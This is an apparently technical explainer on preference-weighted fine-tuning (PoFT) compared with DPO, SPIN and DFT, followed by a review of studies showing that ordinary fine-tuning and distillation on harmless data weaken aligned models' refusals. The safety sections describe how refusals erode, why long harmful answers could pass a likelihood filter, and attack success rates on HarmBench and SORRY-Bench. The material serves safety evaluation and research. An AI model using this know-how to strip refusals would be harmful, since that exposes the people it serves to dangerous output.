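Dividing by each model's own token count makes the scores of different models only approximately comparable. If two models both give a response a total log-probability of −60, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their scores are −0.60 and −0.50. The second score is higher even though both models gave the response the same probability. A difference of 0.1 has little effect on the loss.

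The more important effect is on long responses. If the target model's log-probability is higher by 0.5 per token on a 200-token response, the total difference is 100, and the sigmoid of −100 is effectively zero. Without dividing by length, nearly every response would count either fully or not at all, depending on which model gave it a slightly higher log-probability per token. Averaging over tokens keeps most differences within the range where the sigmoid changes gradually.

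### The weight on each response

The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a training response makes to the weights. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(d)$ with respect to $d$ is $-\sigma(-d)$. Here $d$ is $r_\theta - \bar r$, and only $r_\theta$ changes during training, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{PoFT}} = -\sigma(\bar r - r_\theta)\,\nabla r_\theta$$

The length-normalised SFT loss is $-r_\theta$, with gradient $-\nabla r_\theta$. PoFT therefore has the SFT gradient multiplied by a weight:

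$$\nabla L_{\text{PoFT}} = \tau\,\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \tau = \sigma(\bar r - r_\theta) = \frac{e^{\bar r}}{e^{\bar r} + e^{r_\theta}}$$

For any one response, PoFT moves the model in the same direction as SFT but less far, because it scales the SFT update by a single weight shared by all the tokens in the response. If every response had the same weight, PoFT would be SFT with smaller steps. The model therefore learns something different under PoFT only to the extent that the weights vary between responses.

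For example, the target model might currently score two responses at −1.0, while the aligned LLMs score one at −0.5 and the other at −3.0. The table gives the weights of both responses at the target model's current score, after training has raised that score to −0.4, and at the limit of 0, where the target model gives every token a probability of 1.

| Mean aligned score | Weight at target score −1.0 | Weight at −0.4 | Weight at the limit of 0 |
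|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| −3.0 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At −0.4, the target model scores both responses higher than the aligned LLMs do, and both responses still change its parameters. A log-probability cannot rise above 0, so $\tau$ cannot fall below $e^{\bar r}/(e^{\bar r}+1)$, which is greater than zero for any response to which the aligned LLMs give some probability. Training therefore continues after the target model overtakes the aligned LLMs, with $\tau$ falling smoothly as the model's lead grows.

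Fan and colleagues describe PoFT as soft filtering because, when the target model's score stays the same, as in each column of the table, a higher score from the aligned LLMs increases a response's weight. But responses that the aligned LLMs score low will often get a low score from the target model too. A wrong answer in the training data that all the models score at −3.0 has a weight of 0.5, slightly more than the 0.48 for a good response that the target model has already learned to score at −0.4.

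The bad response loses its influence only as the target model memorises it. As the target's score rises from −3.0 to −1.0, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The formula suggests that PoFT does more to stop the model from fitting odd responses closely later in training than to screen them out at the start.

#### Where training settles

When a training set contains different answers to the same kind of prompt, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the others, and the weights affect the balance between them. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, A and B, and each appears in half of the training examples. A single aligned LLM gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1.

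SFT ends with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, matching the data. The PoFT loss is lowest when the target model gives A about 0.70 and B about 0.30, where the weights are about 0.56 for A and 0.25 for B and the two pushes cancel out. The target model has moved part of the way from the data towards the aligned LLM, though it never trained on that LLM's outputs. It still gives A a lower probability than the aligned LLM does, and B a higher one. It could not give both a higher probability, since each model's probabilities add up to 1. If the aligned LLM had also given each answer 0.5, PoFT would have ended where SFT does.

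### What an aligned model's likelihood measures

A high preference score means that a response is typical of what the aligned LLM would write after that prompt. Good responses are often typical, so the score can serve as a rough guide to quality. Fan and colleagues' benchmark gains give this use some support, but a typical response can still be false or unsafe.

The gardener's clipped answer about weeds was sound, but an assistant that usually opens with a greeting and a numbered list would give its wording a low probability. A false answer in the assistant's usual style could score higher. PoFT can therefore favour an aligned model's style without copying any of its outputs. This is a milder form of what happened when early imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style more readily than its knowledge.

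A factual error can occupy only one token and have almost no effect on how much a response counts. Suppose a 100-token response would score −0.5 with the right number in it, but it contains a wrong one. The aligned LLM gives the wrong number a probability of 0.001, and would have given the right one 0.9. The error lowers the log-probability by about 6.8 and the average per token by 0.068. If the target's score is −1.0, the weight falls from 0.62 to 0.61.

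#### Harmful answers

Fan and colleagues did not test whether PoFT protects safety, and they report in their ethics statement that the data contain no sensitive or offensive content. PoFT might protect it, because an aligned LLM that refuses a dangerous request gives a harmful answer a low probability, so a harmful answer in the training data should receive a low weight.

However, a long set of dangerous instructions could pass through the filter with its weight almost unchanged. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, aligned and base models differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and assign similar probabilities to the rest. Suppose refusal training lowers an aligned LLM's log-probability for each of the first five tokens of a harmful answer by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. In a 20-token answer,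 the average log-probability falls by 1.25, which would reduce a weight of 0.50 to 0.22. In a 300-token answer, the average falls by only 0.08, which would reduce the same weight to 0.48.

The choice of scorers would also matter, because an LLM that learned to follow instructions but never to refuse would not penalize a harmful answer in this way. Like the SFT loss, the PoFT loss has no term for the original model, so it does not directly discourage the target model from drifting away from refusals it already makes.

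Fan and colleagues offer a variant, bi-PoFT, for data with labelled bad responses. It reverses the preference on those responses, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\bar r - r_\theta)$ and training pushes the target's score down, most strongly when that score is far above the aligned LLMs' scores. The bad responses they used were mismatched answers and text with characters inserted, deleted or changed. A developer could label harmful answers in the same way, but that would also need testing.

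### Comparing two responses

Several other objectives use similar mathematics or similar weights. The table sets PoFT beside DPO, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) and dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

| Objective | What training compares or weights | Data needed for each prompt | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoFT | The target's score and the aligned LLMs' scores for the same response | One response | Frozen aligned LLMs |
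| DPO | A preferred response and a rejected one | Two responses and a judgement | A frozen reference model |
| SPIN | A training response and one from the model's previous version | One response | The model's own previous version |
| DFT | Each token, weighted by the target's own probability for it | One response | None |

#### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while keeping a small KL divergence from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was after SFT. A constant $\beta$ sets how much the divergence costs. The best possible model for that goal is

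$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\big(p(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

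$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Unlike PoFT, DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. PoFT can look like a kind of DPO because both losses are the negative log of a sigmoid.

The DPO gradient also has a sigmoid weight, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At the start of training, the target and reference models are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred response's log-probability has risen by 10 and the rejected one's has fallen by 20, the weight is $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05. The weight can approach zero because the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model's output degenerate.

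DPO's reference model keeps the target near its starting point, whereas PoFT's frozen models are other systems that the target is supposed to outscore. Constrained SFT, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, uses a reference model as DPO does but needs only one response per prompt. It limits how much the probabilities of the first few tokens change, since most refusals begin there. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes Constrained SFT as DPO's regularisation without the contrast between responses, and warns that it is less reliable when harmful text can appear anywhere in a response.

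Neither a Bradley-Terry loss nor a reference model guarantees safety. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on the same specialised data and found that SFT and DPO left models most vulnerable to adversarial prompts. ORPO, which combines SFT with a contrast between responses, left them least vulnerable. The experiment paired safe responses with unsafe ones for ORPO, so the result may be due as much to the content of the pairs as to the form of the loss.

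#### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN creates the second response automatically. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, begin with a model that has already been through SFT and return to the prompts in its training set. The current model $p_{\theta_t}$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt, and the next version trains to favour the original training response $y$ over $y'$:

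$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

The new version then generates the next set of answers, and the cycle repeats. The constant $\lambda$ limits how much the model changes in each round.

One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The training response gave buses as historically the most popular choice, with a caveat that it was not based on current data. The model's own answer was fluent and included figures it had probably made up, with 55% of commuters driving and 23% using public transport. After training with answers like this one as the rejected responses, the model's answer contained no percentages.

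Chen, Deng and colleagues applied SPIN to Zephyr-7B-sft-full, one of the models that supplied scores for PoFT. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over several rounds, with smaller gains each time. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the training responses. No version of the model could then distinguish $y$ from $y'$, so there would be nothing left to learn. The quality of the training data therefore limits SPIN. PoFT has a different end point because the aligned LLMs shift the balance between training responses, as the example with answers A and B shows.

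SPIN makes the model's own responses less probable relative to the training responses, whereas SFT on a model's own selected answers makes those answers more probable. We can therefore infer little about whether a method preserves the model's existing behaviour from its use of the model's own text.

### Weighting by the target's own probability

DFT needs neither a second response nor a second model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives it by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses and earns a reward of 1 only when it reproduces the training response exactly. If it does so once in 100 attempts, each success must be weighted by 100 to give the same average gradient as SFT. So SFT behaves like reinforcement learning with a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of producing the training response.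 This factor is very large for improbable responses. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to memorise data to this factor, and remove it by multiplying the SFT gradient by $p$.

The probability of a whole response is too small for stable training, so they apply the correction to each token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t, \qquad p_t = p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

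The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

A language model turns a raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that SFT pushes up the correct token's logit by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. For an objective essentially equivalent to DFT, the push is proportional to $p(1-p)$. For tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, these formulas give 0.5 and 0.9 under SFT, but 0.25 and 0.09 under DFT. DFT therefore pushes harder on the more probable token, the reverse of SFT. The value for SFT never exceeds 1, despite the hidden factor of $1/p$.

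Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five tests from 15.9% to 18.0%, and DFT raised it from 15.9% to 31.6%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered the model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, and DFT raised it from 15.9% to 27.1%.

Li and colleagues found similar gains in mathematics and traced much of the difference to improbable tokens. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.5% after SFT and 10.6% with the DFT-like objective. Ordinary SFT that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 did nearly as well, at 10.3%. But the advantage depended on the model's prior knowledge of the subject. Before training, the models gave tokens in the mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8. The average was about 0.5 for medical reasoning, where the two objectives performed equally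 well, and about 0.01 for puzzles about letters drawn in text characters, where ordinary SFT was better.

A low probability from the target model reduces a token's weight in DFT but raises a response's weight in PoFT. Wu and colleagues contrast DFT with focal loss, an older objective that gives less weight to examples a model already handles well. PoFT resembles focal loss in this respect, but also adjusts the weight using the aligned LLMs' scores. For a token with a probability of 0.01, DFT would cut the SFT gradient to a hundredth of its size. PoFT would keep half of the gradient if the aligned LLMs and the target model gave the whole response the same score, and more than half if the aligned LLMs scored it higher.

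## What the PoFT experiments show

Fan and colleagues compared PoFT with ordinary SFT by training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with each method on the same data for three or four epochs. The main dataset, UltraChat200k, contains the synthetic dialogues also used to train Zephyr-7B-sft-full. The team also used OpenHermes, which has about 240,000 pairs, and the English part of ShareGPT, a bilingual collection of conversations between people and a chatbot.

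The main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests, which cover school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and academic knowledge (MMLU).

### Gains on the leaderboard

PoFT finished ahead of SFT in all six comparisons. The last column of the table averages the gain over all epochs except the first.

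| Base model | Dataset | SFT, last epoch | PoFT, last epoch | Gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraChat200k | 63.26 | 63.74 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraChat200k | 65.71 | 65.90 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes | 63.06 | 65.23 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Mistral-7B | ShareGPT | 63.67 | 64.08 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
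| Llama-3-8B | ShareGPT | 65.44 | 65.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the larger gains on OpenHermes to its wider spread of preference scores. The aligned LLMs gave most responses in UltraChat200k and ShareGPT similar scores, but their scores for OpenHermes responses varied widely. The explanation fits the PoFT formula, though it is based on three datasets.

SFT was also unstable on OpenHermes. Llama-3-8B averaged 64.25 over the later epochs but ended at 63.06, so its score was falling by the end of training. Keeping an earlier checkpoint could have avoided part of that decline without PoFT.

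Most of the smaller gains come from arithmetic. GSM8K accounts for about four fifths or more of the gain in all four comparisons on UltraChat200k and ShareGPT. For example, when Mistral-7B trained on UltraChat200k, PoFT raised its GSM8K score from 42.53 to 44.88, and no other test differed by more than 0.33 points. Llama-3-8B on OpenHermes shows the clearest broad improvement, with all six test scores rising by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

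The chat benchmarks, which the team ran only for Mistral-7B, show the same pattern. The MT-Bench score, out of ten, rose from 5.09 to 5.93 with OpenHermes and by 0.20 or less with the other datasets. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.86% to 5.96% with OpenHermes. With UltraChat200k it rose from 3.98% to 4.10%, a difference of about one of the 805 prompts.

### Poor data and long training

If the spread of scores matters, PoFT should help most when a dataset contains many poor responses. Fan and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B for ten epochs on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets with a reputation for uneven quality. Both PoFT and SFT made the model markedly worse at first. The PoFT models then improved steadily, while the SFT models tended to decline.

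Over ten epochs, a model trained with SFT has plenty of time to memorise bad examples. PoFT reduces the weight on a response as the target model learns it, so performance might degrade less over a long run even if the aligned LLMs' scores contained no information about quality.

The team also added 50,000 deliberately mismatched or corrupted pairs to OpenHermes, about one in six of the resulting total. PoFT outperformed SFT with and without this noise, and its lead was wider on the noisy data. SFT's performance fell sharply in later epochs, most of all when trained with the noise.

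The bi-PoFT variant at first scored below a PoFT model trained only on the original data, then overtook it. Its best score was higher with 100,000 bad pairs than with 50,000. Bi-PoFT needs labels on the bad pairs, which the team already had in this experiment because it had created the noise itself.

Scrambled text and mismatched answers are the easiest bad data to catch because almost any language model will assign them low probability. Fluent errors are harder to catch. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it is hard to separate difficult reasoning steps from noise using probability or loss alone. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) similarly notes that an unexpected token may be valuable new information or a mistake. Both papers discuss probabilities from the model being trained, but an aligned LLM's probabilities have the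 same limitation when a response goes beyond the LLM's knowledge.

Likelihood may be more dependable for judging whole datasets. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 SFT models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that perplexity consistently predicted how well SFT would work.

### Weighting compared with filtering

A simpler way to deal with poor responses is to remove them before training. Fan and colleagues tried three established filters on OpenHermes, using each to filter out 20% of the data. InsTag counts the topics and intentions in an instruction, and Deita relies on a scorer that its developers trained with ChatGPT's help. The remaining one, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), measures how much the prompt helps a model to predict the response. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, give it as a ratio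 of two losses:

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the response given the prompt}}{\text{loss on the response alone}}$$

If the loss is 1.5 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, the IFD is 0.8. The filter selects for high ratios, meaning responses that remain hard to predict even with the prompt. PoFT instead favours responses to which the aligned LLMs assign high probability.

The team also filtered by the aligned LLMs' preference scores. These are the results for Mistral-7B after the last epoch.

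| Filter applied to OpenHermes | SFT | PoFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.94 | 63.52 |
| Preference score | 62.14 | 64.69 |
| IFD | 64.71 | 64.95 |
| InsTag | 64.04 | 64.27 |
| Deita | 64.31 | 64.49 |

Plain SFT on IFD-filtered data beat PoFT on the full dataset by 1.19 points, and SFT with either of the other established filters also beat PoFT. Adding PoFT after one of these filters raised the score by only 0.18 to 0.24 points, so a developer who already filters well would gain little from PoFT, at least on this dataset.

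The preference-score row fits less well with the idea that PoFT works by recognising good data. Using the score to filter data for SFT added 0.20 points, far less than the other filters did, while using it as a weight inside PoFT added 1.58 on the full dataset. When the team varied how much data to keep, SFT did best with the top-scoring 40%, so the scores do partly reflect quality. But much of PoFT's gain may come from the way its weights shrink during training.

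Fan and colleagues did not compare filtering with training on a random subset of the same size, and later tests found random selection hard to beat. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples chosen from 200,000. IFD selection averaged 38.7 over seven tasks, compared with 42.2 for random selection balanced across data sources. With 5.8 million examples to choose from, IFD averaged 35.8 and balanced random selection averaged 41.1.

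IFD's results varied greatly by task. In the smaller pool, compared with balanced random selection, it raised the AlpacaEval score from 33.2 to 45.9 but lowered the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 80.6 to 57.9. Xia and colleagues tested IFD and other methods in which a language model scores its own training data, using two very large datasets, one of them OpenHermes 2.5. Hardly any of the methods clearly beat random selection. Choosing a small subset from a huge pool is a different task from trimming a dataset of 240,000 pairs, so these findings don't contradict the results in the table. They do make it risky to assume that IFD would beat PoFT elsewhere.

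### Scoring responses or rewriting them

An aligned LLM can also improve a dataset by replacing its answers, but a model trained on those answers imitates the aligned LLM, which PoFT avoids. Fan and colleagues had each of their three scorers write new responses to the OpenHermes prompts and trained Mistral-7B on each set with ordinary SFT. Separately, they ran PoFT on the original responses with one scorer at a time. Together, the experiments compare using an aligned LLM to write responses with using it to score them.

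| Aligned LLM | Its own leaderboard score | Mistral-7B after SFT on its answers | Mistral-7B after PoFT with it as sole scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.16 | 63.16 | 64.29 |
| Zephyr-7B-sft-full | 58.17 | 62.30 | 64.18 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 60.30 | 60.18 | 62.95 |

SFT on the original answers scored 61.94, and PoFT with all three scorers scored 63.52. Replacing the original answers with Llama's raised the SFT score by 1.22 points and Zephyr's raised it by 0.36, while Yi's lowered it by 1.76. The paper says regenerated answers led to "performance degradation", but that was true only of Yi's. The experiment does support the claim that imitation was worse than PoFT. For every aligned LLM, using it as a scorer gave a result between 1.1 and 2.8 points higher than training on its answers.

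A teacher's own score did not determine its student's score. Zephyr's student scored four points higher than Zephyr, and Yi's student scored the same as Yi. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' argument that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining.

The original OpenHermes answers were probably also written by models. Xia and colleagues describe OpenHermes 2.5, a version with over a million examples, as mostly generated text. If the smaller version is similar, the experiment replaced one set of model-written answers with another, and the original models may have been stronger than a 6-billion-parameter Yi. It is therefore weak evidence about imitation in general. Fan and colleagues describe no check on whether the new answers were correct. They report only leaderboard scores for these models, and imitation might have done better on the chat benchmarks, where style counts for more.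 Mistral-7B did none of the rewriting itself, so the experiment doesn't show how self-generated responses would compare.

### PoFT followed by DPO

A developer can use PoFT in place of SFT and then apply DPO. The team tested this with Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. PoFT followed by DPO had a leaderboard average of 65.88 and an MT-Bench score of 7.04, compared with 65.18 and 6.84 for SFT followed by DPO. Zephyr-7B-beta, an existing model also trained with SFT and DPO, scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, at 7.11.

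After DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate was 25.09% for the model first trained with SFT and 27.83% for the model first trained with PoFT. SFT alone had scored below 5% on every dataset, so most of the SFT model's final win rate came from DPO. PoFT's lead of 2.74 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.06 that Fan and colleagues report for the PoFT version.

### Chance, tuning and the missing control

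The standard deviations in the main results measure variation between epochs of a training run, not between runs with different random seeds. A seed determines random details of training, such as the order of the examples, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the result depends on them. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which also used UltraChat200k for SFT and then UltraFeedback for preference training, averages its results over five seeds. Without such repeats, a gain of 0.19 points could easily be due to chance.

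PoFT showed gains in all six comparisons, which is harder to dismiss as chance. If PoFT made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen once in 64 tries. However, the comparisons share datasets and scorers, so they are not fully independent.

The choice of hyperparameters, the settings that control training, can affect scores much more than PoFT did. Zephyr-7B-sft-full used the same base model and dataset as the first SFT baseline, but it scored 58.17, while the baseline scored 63.26. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap of about five points to their choice of hyperparameters. The gap is more than ten times PoFT's gain in the same comparison.

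The results with different scorers raise further doubts. On OpenHermes, scoring with Llama alone or Zephyr alone worked better than averaging all three scorers. Using only the lowest of the three scores for each response (64.13) or only the highest (64.30) also beat the mean (63.52). Either averaging hurts on this dataset, or differences of 0.6 to 0.8 points arise by chance. All these variants beat SFT, which is encouraging, but they were all compared with the same SFT run.

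No independent replication of PoFT seems to have appeared. Later research has mostly taken a different approach. *PriFT* (2026) lists a series of recent methods that, like DFT, take their weights from the predictions of the model being trained, so they need no outside scorer.

The closest later work is Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*. They derive an ideal weight for a token from its probability $p^*$ under the expert that wrote the data and its probability $q$ under the target model:

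$$w = q\left(\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The bracketed term grows as the expert's confidence rises relative to the target's, much as PoFT's weight grows with the gap between the aligned LLMs' score and the target's. The factor $q$ reduces the weight on very improbable tokens. The team had no access to the expert's probabilities, so it replaced $p^*$ with a constant, 0.93. It also set negative weights to zero. A token with $q = 0.5$ has a weight of about 1.29, one with $q = 0.01$ has a weight of about 0.07, and one with $q$ above 0.93 has a weight of zero.

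InfoSFT beat both SFT and DFT in mathematics on all three models that Sabbaghi and colleagues tested. InfoSFT is a different objective from PoFT, so this result doesn't test PoFT, but it shows that a model can benefit from weights based on a fixed level of confidence. Fan and colleagues did not run the obvious control for PoFT, which would replace the aligned LLMs' mean score with a constant. If that version did as well as PoFT, the aligned LLMs would be unnecessary.

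### Base models have no refusals to lose

All the target models were base checkpoints that had not been through safety training, so they had no safety alignment for PoFT to preserve or erode. TruthfulQA is the benchmark closest to a safety test, but it measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so a model can score well on it and still answer any dangerous request.

The experiments are evidence that PoFT improves instruction tuning, but they don't measure whether a model stays safe. To measure that, researchers would have to start with a model that already refuses harmful requests, fine-tune one copy with SFT and another with PoFT, and count harmful answers and false refusals before and after. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be a natural choice. Its leaderboard score of 68.16 was already higher than that of every model the team trained from the Llama-3-8B base.

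## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety already present

Developers who adapt a language model to a product often start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. They may fine-tune it to solve arithmetic problems, sort news stories or answer general questions. This training can weaken the model's refusals even if the data contains nothing about safety.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

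Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety in their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They sent the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one epoch on Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the top score for harm.

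In both models, refusals to help with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other refusals, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those topics less well. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. People who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards can do so far more thoroughly, but a developer with no such aim may not think to check for damage.

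*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports how fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly affected the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before training, they used keywords to remove harmful prompts and safety refusals from both datasets. They tested the model on 520 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the answer the top harm score. The attack success rate was 0% before training. After one epoch, it averaged 34.6% with Alpaca and 44.8% with Dolly, over five runs each.

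Newer models lose safety too, but the size of the loss varies widely between models. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), ordinary SFT on Dolly raised the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that Gemma-2-9B answered from 12% to 46%. The share rose only from 13% to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 36% to 42% for Qwen2.5-3B.

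Ordinary fine-tuning does not always weaken safety. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7% before training and 8% afterwards, and its rates on two other safety tests fell slightly. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the HarmBench rate reached 93%. Topic labels are very short responses, so training on them may do little to change how a model begins an answer to a dangerous question.

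### How much a safety score depends on chance

Most of these studies rely on few training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the results vary when nothing important changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on a random subset of Alpaca, each containing 14,624 pairs. They trained each model on each dataset for five epochs with five random seeds, saving the model after every epoch. Including a control experiment on Llama, this produced 150 checkpoints.

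They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe instructions, which cover 44 kinds of risk. Their harmfulness score is the share of instructions that a model fulfils, as judged by a smaller language model that the benchmark's developers trained for this purpose. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination of model and dataset, and the score then kept rising or stayed high as training continued.

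The exact score was much less stable. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of about 40 instructions. These tests seem to have been run at a temperature of 0.7, where the model chooses its words partly at random, so the seed did not cause all of the spread. If each instruction had an independent 78% chance of success, the scores from five tests of one unchanged model would typically span four or five percentage points. Fraser and colleagues also chose this example as their most extreme.

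A researcher who compared only one run of each method could conclude that one was safer when the difference was due to chance. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 random arithmetic problems gave an average attack success rate of 41%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Gemma's 34-point rise on SORRY-Bench is hard to explain by chance, but Llama's three-point rise could easily be noise.

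A count of refusals also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. One SORRY-Bench instruction is to write insults to use against a relative over politics. After training on Dolly, the Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy and the Mistral model produced a string of abuse, but the judge counted both as fulfilling the request. In another case, the same Llama checkpoint rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote racist text on the next.

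Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, and its harmfulness score fell. According to OpenAI's log, the company checked the new model against its usage policies before releasing it. The team concluded that OpenAI had added safeguards somewhere in the process, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself. The tuned model still produced some threats and insults that the original had not.

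### Training a model on its own answers

The loss might come from the content of the data or from the mechanics of fine-tuning. To separate these possibilities, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on those answers, again using five seeds.

Training on self-generated answers left the model far less harmful than training on the original answers did. After one epoch on the self-generated version of Dolly, it was safer than at the start, and after more training it was slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues show these results only in a graph, so the exact size of the difference is not available.

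Both versions used the same questions and the same training method, which stored the model's weights at reduced precision and trained a small set of added weights, so the method alone cannot explain the larger loss of safety. The answers must matter, which is why some researchers try rewriting training data in the model's own words.

The control doesn't show which feature of the answers matters, because a model's own answers differ from the originals in facts, wording, length and layout at once. Fraser and colleagues call the originals human-written, but Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model, so for that dataset the control compares two models' answers.

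Fraser and colleagues also did not measure whether the model improved at anything. Its own answers were already probable, so training on them would have changed its weights less, and training that teaches a model little will usually do little to weaken its safety. A stricter test would compare the refusals of two models that had improved equally on some task.

Fraser and colleagues may also have started from base models. They describe their models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to versions without "Instruct" in the name, which is how Meta and Mistral label their instruction-tuned models. If so, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise in harmfulness would come from learning to answer requests of any kind. A base model trained on its own text would not learn to do that. The control needs repeating on a model that clearly refuses harmful requests at the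 start.

### Distillation and the chat template

Distillation from an aligned teacher can also weaken a student's refusals. Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger chat models into smaller ones of the same family, using only Dolly's harmless prompts. Their loss gave equal weight to the ordinary SFT loss on Dolly's reference answers and a term that pulled the student towards the teacher's probabilities for each token.

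They also varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each request. They trained one copy of each student with its chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and another with plain headings for the instruction and the response. They then tested both copies with the chat template, as a deployed assistant would use it.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student answered, in percent.

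| Student and test | Before distillation | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

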